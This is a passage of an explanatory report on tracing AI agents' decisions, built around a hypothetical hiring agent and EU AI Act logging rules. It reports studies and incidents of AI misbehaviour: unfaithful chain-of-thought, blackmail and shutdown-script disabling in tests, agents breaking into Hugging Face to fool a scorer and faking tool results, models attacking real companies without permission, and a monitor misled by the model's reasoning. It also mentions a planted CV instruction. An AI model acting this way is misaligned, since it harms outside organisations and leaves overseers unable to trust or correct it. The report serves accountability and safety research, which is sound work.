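- The user's request: the recruiter asked for the best five of 240 applicants, so the agent may have been looking for reasons to cut the list.
- The operator's standing instructions: besides a reason for every rejection, the operator wants fast hiring and tells the agent to finish promptly.
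- Another agent's delegation: the main agent asked the sub-agent only to check a certificate, so the sub-agent had no reason to care who got the job.
- Instructions planted in a text: a rival applicant could have hidden a line in a CV telling the agent to prefer people without career gaps.
- A subgoal formed during the run: after one unconfirmed certificate, the agent may have decided to clear away every doubtful case before ranking the rest.
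- A tendency acquired in training: the model may mark down career gaps, or may try to finish any task whatever stands in the way.

An agent can pursue several objectives at once. If it was pursuing speed, it would have acted differently had speed not mattered. An objective therefore needs a counterfactual test like any other cause, although records and the agent's own reasoning can narrow down the candidates.

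### Who authorised what

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a delegation record for every transfer of authority, listing who gave the authority, who received it, its scope and any limits on its use. The chain of records runs from the user through each agent to the tools, and nobody may remove or reorder earlier entries. The chain records the user's intent as a prompt, an approval or a signed grant. A signed grant, or mandate, is the strongest of these because the signer can't easily deny it later.

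For the hiring run, the records might contain:

| From | To | Authority given | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Main agent | Rank 240 applicants and name five | Use the hiring criteria |
| Operator | Main agent | Search the web and use a sub-agent | Finish promptly; give a reason for every rejection |
| Main agent | Sub-agent | Check the certificates that applicants list | Public web pages only |

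If an instruction appears in the agent's context without such a record, as a line hidden in a CV would, the investigator should examine it more closely. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want each change in permission, such as an approval, revocation or expiry, to be recorded so that an auditor can tell which permissions were in force at any time. If the recruiter had issued the hiring criteria this way, the auditor could see that the certificate requirement had expired before the run.

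However, knowing what an agent was authorised to do doesn't establish its motive. The recruiter authorised the agent to rank people by the criteria, but the agent could have marked down career gaps while appearing to follow them. An agent can also exceed its authority while pursuing an authorised aim. In several incidents in 2026, Claude models attacked companies without permission, apparently to finish the exercise in their instructions.

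### What the agent's reasoning is worth as evidence

The agent's written reasoning is the obvious place to look for a motive. Researchers test how reliable such reasoning is by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a suggestion that a certain answer is right. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether it acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

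Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The measurement is uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also depends on which text the investigator reads. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an operator that stores only final answers would lose most of this evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap further.

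Some researchers think hint tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a mention doesn't prove influence, because a model may bring up the hint only while checking an answer it has already reached.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on difficult medical diagnoses that they got right less than 1% of the time without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, but the reasoning almost never mentioned its influence. This addresses another objection, that models can often answer test questions without reasoning and that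 their reasoning should be more revealing when they need it.

The explanation from Bürger and colleagues is that a model may need written steps for one part of a task but not another. It might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, yet take account of the patient's age without mentioning it. A career gap could likewise affect a ranking without appearing in the written reasoning. They expect reasoning to reveal more about matters that take many consecutive steps to work through. In earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues, which probably met that condition, monitoring worked almost perfectly.

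An investigator can replay the hiring agent's decision with and without the career gap to estimate how often its reasoning omits the gap's influence. Suppose the agent rejects applicant 117 in 16 of 20 runs with the gap and in 8 of 20 when the investigator closes it, so at least eight of the 16 rejections depended on the gap. If the reasoning cites the gap in only two of the 16, it leaves the gap out of at least three-quarters of the rejections that depended on it. That could show that the agent's reasoning is unreliable in general, but it wouldn't settle what happened to applicant 117 on Wednesday.

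*Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the model at different places in its reasoning to find where a hint takes effect. If the investigator did this with the hiring agent, a slow rise in the rejection rate at later restart points would suggest a slight bias that builds up, while a sudden jump would suggest that one sentence was responsible.

Agents do not reliably report their own misconduct. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave four models a tool for reporting it. When using the tool was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted a report and none of the most serious ones.

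### Separating motives by changing the instructions

When two motives would produce the same action, an experimenter can tell them apart by separately varying the conditions that would trigger each one. In Anthropic's agentic misalignment experiments of 2025, models handled email for a fictional company and had a chance to blackmail somebody or leak secrets. The researchers separately varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions and whether the company was about to replace the model. Misbehaviour only under the threat of replacement would have pointed to self-preservation, and only under the conflict, to the assigned goal. Either condition alone was enough for some models to misbehave, and the misbehaviour disappeared when neither was present.

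Behaviour caused by unclear instructions can also seem to reveal a motive. In another test from 2025, models working through maths problems sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind noticed that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When they specified that allowing the shutdown did, the models stopped disabling the script.

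The hiring agent may have faced a similar conflict. The operator wanted fast hiring, the recruiter wanted the best five people, and neither said what to do when a doubtful certificate would take time to check. The investigator could vary both instructions and count how often the agent rejects applicant 117 without a second check. The results might be:

| Operator's instruction to finish promptly | Recruiter's request | Rejections without a second check, in 40 runs |
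|---|---|---|
| Present | As written | 30 |
| Removed | As written | 10 |
| Present | Adds that accuracy comes before speed | 6 |
| Removed | Adds that accuracy comes before speed | 5 |

With the original request, the operator's instruction adds 20 rejections in 40 runs. Once the recruiter sets a priority, it adds one, which could easily be chance. This suggests that the agent was resolving an unclear conflict in favour of speed and would have given up speed if told to. If a dislike of career gaps had been the main motive, the rejection rate would probably have stayed high in all four rows. That dislike may still explain some of the remaining rejections, and the pairs of applications with and without a gap are a better test of that.

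The added sentence might also work just by reminding the agent to check things, whatever its objective, so the investigator should try other wordings and a placebo sentence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

About 700 agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

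The investigators had two main sets of records. One was a copy of an unauthorised message board, on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the board.

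The records show how a subgoal can grow out of an assigned task. Each agent had to extract a secret piece of data from a target program by one specified method. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be solved that way. Agents on the board soon worked out how to calculate the data without solving the task. But they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that a scorer would check how they got it, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

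METR considered several motives for joining the attack. It had AI agents tag the reasoning of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
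| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had more than one motive. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about learning how the scorer worked, not about stealing answers. The agents' behaviour partly supports this. Many were already confident that their task had no proper solution to steal, and before the attack most activity on the board was about ways to fool the evaluation.

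Obedience to other agents is a weaker explanation, since only a quarter of the sample mentioned an assignment. Agents may still have treated requests on the board as instructions, and one researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in some situations. It is also unlikely that the agents attacked because they mistakenly thought they had permission. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that had concluded otherwise.

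METR also asked whether the agents were hiding from people. Agents faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts, but all the fakes that METR found were small tests, and the reasoning behind them concerned the automated scorer. Agents rarely wrote about evading human detection. No agent tried to alert a person, and only three to six considered it.

METR did not check the tags in detail. It thinks the two leading motives often overlapped, because an agent might want another agent's transcript to learn about the scorer. The tagging relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

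The most serious limitation is that OpenAI had deactivated the model behind the other 95%, so METR could not rerun an attacker with accurate information about the scorer to see whether it would still have joined. METR's conclusion about motive therefore rests largely on what the agents wrote. The investigation also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, although The Decoder reported that METR had earlier called for investigations that would.

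### Anthropic's revised account of its own incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic first thought the models had made an honest mistake, attacking real targets because they believed everything was simulated, but the results of rerunning the models changed its mind.

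In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that explanation and added a fourth incident. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. It now had complete transcripts of the runs, each 10 to 34 hours long, and could examine them in four ways: reading the reasoning, interrupting a run with questions, editing a transcript and letting the model continue, and measuring the model's internal activity.

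In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed the tool results from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way in the original run. The model could recognise the evidence, so something in the run had biased its reading. An investigator could do the same with applicant 117 by showing fresh copies of the sub-agent's model the application and the Cardiff profile and asking whether the two documents describe the same person.

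Anthropic then edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. The share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its actions more. However, adding a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet always stopped the original plan.

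Momentum also seems to have affected whether the model stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of its own steps followed the reminder.

Claude Opus 4.7 was a different case. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had almost the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic varied the evidence on each point separately:

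| Added to the transcript | Continuations with any action against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This is good evidence that the model was influenced by its assumption that it had permission, and not by the fact that the company was real. It doesn't excuse the model, which almost never questioned whether it had permission and always admitted that it had none when asked who had granted it.

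A single run can be misleading. The third model, an internal research model, broke off its attack in one run after recognising a real company's name, which looked like concern for outsiders. But when Anthropic restarted the run from that point, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of continuations. In a further test, Anthropic told the model that it could, without penalty, end a task it could no longer complete. It then always gave up within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests it attacked others because it was trying to finish the task and saw no acceptable way to stop.

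Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign of goals beyond the task or of attempts to evade oversight. It considers the measurements of internal activity only weak evidence, and it has not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth. The continuations also began partway through runs that had already gone wrong, so they may make the models seem more prone to misbehave than they are. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

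Anthropic trusts comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts more than any single rate. But it also says it generally trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than reruns, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is hard to reconcile with its mistake in July and with its test of a monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor, itself a language model, flagged about 1% of actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not, because the talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that even readable and faithful reasoning is useful only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour. Anyone reviewing the rejection of applicant 117 should therefore judge what the agent did from its tool calls and their results before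 reading its explanation.

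## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

Most of the EU AI Act's duties, including logging, apply to high-risk systems, and the hiring agent is one. The logging duties for hiring systems begin on 2 December 2027, so none applied when the agent rejected applicant 117 on Wednesday 7 October 2026. Even after that date, an operator could probably comply without recording everything an investigator would need to trace such a rejection to its cause.

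### When an agent is high-risk

According to the European Commission's Q&A page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act has no separate category for agents. Its rules for AI systems apply to them, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and some form of interface, which makes it an AI system.

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Article 6(1) covers systems that are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, or are such products themselves, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Point 4 of that list includes systems intended for recruitment, in particular to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example and mentions hiring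 as a case where it can be hard to tell whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged someone.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human assessment. The operator probably couldn't claim this exemption by arguing that the agent only draws up a shortlist and the recruiter decides whom to hire. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation can't count as preparatory.

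The exemption also never applies to profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their performance at work. An agent that ranks 240 people by their suitability for a job is profiling them, and the memory note about who tends to leave early is itself a prediction of behaviour.

### Systems made of several agents

The sub-agent is harder to classify because checking whether a certificate exists looks like a narrow procedural task, so the sub-agent might be exempt if assessed on its own. But if every agent were assessed separately, an operator could divide a hiring agent into a dozen small agents and argue that none of them was high-risk.

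The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (published 19 May 2026) seem to rule this out. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports that the guidelines extend to interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The sub-agent's search and its report on applicant 117 served the hiring decision, so on this reading they are part of the high-risk system and should appear in its logs.

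The European Commission (2026) published the guidelines as a draft for comment and doesn't appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final version would only set out the Commission's interpretation, which the courts need not follow.

### Who has which duties

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. In the hiring case, the operator is the provider, because it built the agent and offers it under its own name. The recruiter's employer is the deployer, because it uses the agent under its own authority. The model company and any other firm that hosts the sub-agent are suppliers to the operator.

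If the employer had instead told a general-purpose assistant to rank its applicants, it would probably have given that assistant a high-risk purpose and so become its provider under Article 25. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that the original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing.

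However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The employer would then have all the provider's duties but little of the information it needs to carry them out.

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The EU's amendment explicitly names AI models and adds fines for breaking this rule.

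This agreement is the operator's best legal means of getting facts that only the model company has, such as when it changed the serving software or whether the training data included hiring decisions. But the agreement only has to cover what the operator needs to meet its own obligations. If those obligations don't include recording how the model company served each call, the company can decline to provide that information.

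### Article 12, clause by clause

Article 12 is the logging requirement itself. The text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces with the new dates, has three paragraphs.

The first paragraph requires high-risk systems to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The system itself must be able to make the record, so one that a recruiter types up afterwards wouldn't satisfy the requirement. But the paragraph doesn't define an event or specify what an entry must contain, so the operator could argue that OpenTelemetry's default record of a memory search is enough, even without the text of the note.

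The first paragraph also doesn't explicitly require anyone to switch the logging on. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs that the system generates, which implies that it generates some. A provider that delivered its agent with logging off and never told the deployer how to turn it on would struggle to show that the logs could serve their purpose.

The second paragraph sets out what that job is. The logs must give a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, by recording events relevant to three things:

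- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
- post-market monitoring, which is the provider's continuing check on how its system performs in use
- monitoring by the deployer, which has to watch how the system operates and tell the provider and the authorities if it finds a risk

A substantial modification is a change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose and that the provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment, the check it makes before selling the system. On the night before the rejection, the alias the agent used moved from model-A-0915 to model-A-1006. If the operator had planned for such updates and tested the new version, this was probably not a substantial modification. If the new version marks down career gaps and would have failed the original bias tests,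 it may well have been one. In both cases, someone has to be able to see from the log that the model changed, so there is a strong argument that Article 12 requires the log to record which version responded, although the article doesn't mention model versions.

The argument for logging the memory note is weaker. The note could create a risk to fundamental rights, so reading it was arguably a relevant event. But the provider has to decide which events are relevant when it designs the system, and the note did not exist then. A provider that had not considered what its agent might write to memory could have left memory out of the log.

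None of the three purposes is to explain an individual decision to the person it affected. A log that serves all three might show that the agent's rejection rate for people with career gaps rose in October, but not why the agent rejected applicant 117.

The third paragraph is the only one with fixed minimum contents, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. For each use, the log must be able to record:

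- the date and time at which the use started and ended
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the results

The Act has no similar list for recruitment. If it did, the log would at least have to identify the version of the hiring criteria and the person who approved the shortlist. The biometric list covers input data only when there was a match, so a direct copy of that rule for hiring might cover the five people on the shortlist and leave out the 235 who were rejected.

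### How long the logs must be kept

Three retention periods are easy to confuse, partly because they come from different articles:

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated logs | Provider | Six months | 19 |
| Automatically generated logs | Deployer | Six months | 26(6) |
| Technical documentation | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market | 18 |

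Both articles on logs require them to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, with a minimum of six months. The ten-year period doesn't apply to logs. An employer may need to keep hiring logs for more than six months, since time limits for discrimination claims vary between member states and some are years long. Other EU or national law can lengthen or shorten the period, and both articles mention data protection law in particular.

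Providers and deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent" that they control them. If the operator hosts the agent and the employer sees only the shortlist, the operator has to keep the logs and the employer may have none to keep. Neither article covers the model company's copy of the prompts, because the company is not the provider or deployer of the hiring agent. The company can delete its copy after 30 days unless its contract with the operator requires otherwise.

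Neither article requires a particular way to detect tampering, such as hash chains or outside witnesses, so a log that its holder can edit may satisfy both.

### What the documentation adds

Some facts missing from the logs should appear in the technical documentation, which the provider has to prepare before it puts the system on the market. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, which include the version of the system and its relation to earlier versions, how the system interacts with other software and AI systems, what it was designed to optimise for, and any use of pre-trained systems from third parties. Where relevant, the provider also has to describe the training data, including where it came from and how the provider selected it.

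The provider must also give the deployer instructions for use that explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. An employer that receives a file of unexplained codes from the operator therefore has grounds to object.

All this describes the system in general. For the hiring agent, the documentation might state that a sub-agent checks certificates on public web pages, but it wouldn't record that on 7 October the sub-agent found a bookkeeper in Cardiff with the same name as applicant 117.

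### Who can see the records

The Act gives authorities, but not Applicant 117, a right to see the logs. Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs the provider controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can also obtain the documentation and the data sets used to develop the system. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities.

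Anyone who believes a firm has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Applicant 117 could also go to a national equality body. Under Article 77, as amended, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for records that firms keep under the Act, and the authority must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. Such a body might get logs that the applicant can't.

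If the same company or corporate group had developed both the model and the hiring agent, the Commission's AI Office would normally be in charge instead of a national authority. The AI Office can order a firm to provide access to its system and explain it, which might allow investigators to run the agent again. It can also order the firm to retain any data needed to assess compliance, much as the New York court did with OpenAI.

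### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to get "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

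Applicant 117 would ask the employer for an explanation, since the duty to provide one isn't the operator's. The employer could reply that the agent ranked all 240 applicants, that the recruiter accepted its shortlist without changes, and that the agent gave insufficient payroll experience as its reason for the rejection. All of this would be true, but it would leave out the mistaken certificate report. The replays suggest that the agent would probably have shortlisted the applicant without that report.

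The text of Article 86 doesn't settle whether this reply is enough. If the "main elements" are the reasons the employer uses to justify the decision, the reply may be complete. If they are the factors that changed the outcome, the employer would need the results of a replay, and the Act doesn't require anyone to run one or to keep the material needed to do so. Applicant 117 can argue that an explanation can't be meaningful when it omits the fact that changed the outcome, and the employer can answer that it passed on the only reason it had.

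### Reporting a serious incident

Causation matters more directly in Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include malfunctions of the system that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The mistaken certificate report alone probably isn't a serious incident, but a preference against career gaps might lead to one. EU law doesn't specifically protect people with career gaps, but women are more likely to have them because of childcare. A rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage can be indirect sex discrimination unless the employer can justify it.

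The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or for a widespread infringement, which affects people in several member states. A provider that doesn't have all the facts in time can file an incomplete report and complete it later.

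"Reasonable likelihood" is a much lower standard than proof. If the certificate report was the cause, the replays with and without it would surely meet that standard. If the cause was a preference against gaps, the test with paired applications would probably be enough to show a link between the model and the pattern of rejections. The operator wouldn't have to identify the training data responsible before reporting, and an unfinished investigation doesn't extend the deadline.

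After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission.

Investigators can safely read the logs or replay the run on a separate copy of the agent with its own copy of the memory, because neither step changes the live system. Deleting the note from the live system to see whether the shortlists improve would alter the system and might destroy evidence. Rebuilding the search index has the same problem because it would overwrite the old hiring criteria.

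The rule has two weaknesses for an agent. It covers investigations, so an operator might claim that correcting the memory was just a repair. It also restricts only the provider. If the agent uses an alias and the model company points the alias to another version the next day, the system changes without the operator doing anything. An operator that suspects an incident should therefore copy the memory and the index at once, and switch from the alias to the fixed version of the model that ran.

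### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities to enforce them. The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, including hiring agents, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product rules. The wording of the three articles is unchanged.

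Accounts of the amendment don't always give reliable dates. The amending regulation records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signing on 8 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, states that Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 29 May.

Articles 73 and 86 of the Act weren't postponed, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But both cover only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, is still postponed. A claim by Applicant 117 under Article 86 would therefore probably fail today.

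Agents already in use may be exempt for longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the operator first sold the hiring agent in 2026 and never changed its design, a private employer could still be using it in 2029 without any of these duties, including the duty to explain.

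Few agents are likely to stay unchanged for that long, because model companies retire old versions. The European Union hasn't specified whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design. It seems to for a hiring agent, because the model makes nearly every judgement. An operator that only moved to a minor update would have a stronger argument that the change wasn't significant.

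There are further exceptions for products. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit particular requirements, possibly including Articles 12 and 19, because other EU product law gives equivalent protection. Machinery has moved out of the main regime, and the Commission must add matching requirements, including some on logs, to the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028. A factory robot may therefore have different logging duties from a hiring agent.

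### Fines

A provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if its system can't generate the required logs or if it fails to keep them. The same limits apply to a deployer that doesn't keep its logs. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the European Union has extended this to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies.

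For a large operator with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €30 million, because that is more than €15 million. For a small operator with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is also 3%, or €600,000, because that is less than €15 million. Giving the authorities false or misleading information, such as invented logs, carries a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

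The EU-wide list of fines doesn't include Article 73, on reporting incidents, or Article 86, on explaining decisions. Each member state sets the penalty for breaking them, so it may differ between countries. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the firms it supervises up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking any provision that applies to them. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a firm that refuses to answer a formal request for information or submit to an inspection.

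### The two logging standards

The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but they must then show that their method meets the requirements.

Two standards on logging are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as an international technical specification and prEN 18229-1 as a European standard that refers to it and connects it to the Act.

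*AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is much narrower than tracing an output to its causes. On 7 October the hiring agent was ranking job applicants, which is what the operator built it to do. If its configuration matched the approved one, the log would have met this definition without showing why applicant 117 lost a place.

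The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event. The second certificate check that the agent never ordered could qualify, but most logging software records only what the agent did. The provider must also choose a level of traceability based on the harm that could result. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Applicant 117 can't get the job once someone else has it, so the operator might have to keep hiring logs for longer than six months.

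ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard, is closer to what an investigator would want. It mentions three sources of information for a log:

- communication between users and the system, which would include the recruiter's request
- communication between the system and its components, which would include the sub-agent's message if the sub-agent is part of the system
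- the use of stored or external data, which would include the memory note, the criteria and the web page

But these items are optional. The provider chooses which events to log according to risk. The log has to connect one event to another only if doing so is necessary to manage a risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. An operator that judged memory to be low-risk could leave it out.

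The draft does require the provider to explain and justify its criteria for choosing which events to log, and the accuracy of any timestamps. An investigator who finds no record of the memory note could use that explanation to check whether the operator decided against logging memory or never considered it. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, which is the difficulty with a note that the agent wrote itself.

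Neither standard gives providers the legal benefit yet. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the hiring rules take effect. Smith reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed both as under development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project entry, gives the international standard a 2026 date in its title but lists the European version as a final draft. According to the European Parliament, the only harmonised standard for high-risk systems published by October 2026 was on quality management. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

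### The Act's coverage of each link

The table shows how the Act treats the five links that could lead back from the rejection of applicant 117, and the question of which one caused it. "Named" means the Act mentions the information, though often as part of the documentation rather than the logs. "Implied" means one of the Act's purposes seems to require the information, but a provider could argue otherwise.

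| Link | Named | Implied | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version of the whole system, in the technical documentation | A log entry when model-A-1006 replaced model-A-0915 | How the model company served each call |
| Training data | Description of the data, where relevant; access to development data for authorities | Information from the model company, by written agreement | Any connection between training examples and the rejection |
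| Retrieved data and memory | Input data and reference database, for remote biometric identification only | Use of outdated criteria or of a note that could lead to discrimination | The exact text the agent read, and the history of the note |
| Tools and other agents | Interaction with other AI systems, in the technical documentation | Handovers that could create a risk, such as the certificate check | The search terms, the Cardiff profile and the sub-agent's unreported doubt |
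| Objective | Intended purpose, and what the designers meant the system to optimise for | Instructions that take the agent outside its intended purpose | The recruiter's and operator's instructions in this run, and the agent's motive |
| Cause of the rejection | Causal link, for serious incidents; main elements of the decision, for the applicant | Enough evidence to investigate an incident | Replay, or the means to carry it out |

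## Whether lower-risk systems should be traceable too

Article 12 leaves gaps even for a hiring agent, and it doesn't apply to most agents. A meeting-scheduling agent reads its user's email and calendar, suggests times and sends invitations. A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a company's computers. Neither is normally high-risk, because the Act's list of sensitive uses doesn't include arranging meetings or writing software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the Act's transparency rules for both, along with data-protection law for the scheduling agent and EU cybersecurity law for a coding agent whose code goes into products.

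### What already applies outside the high-risk class

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an agent must disclose the person it is acting for. A scheduling agent that emails a supplier therefore has to identify itself as an AI and name its user. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to disclose this whenever an interaction is reasonably likely. The guidelines aren't binding, and they exclude calls between AI systems that no person is meant to see.

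Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. The mark shows that an AI produced the content, but not which run produced it or why, and Article 50 does not require anyone to keep a log.

Article 95 tells the AI Office and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, under which firms would apply some or all of the high-risk requirements, including logging, to other systems. A firm that ignores such a code breaks no rule. However, a provider that claims its system poses no significant risk, even though it is on the sensitive list, has to document that assessment and register the system, a duty that the European Union simplified in July but kept.

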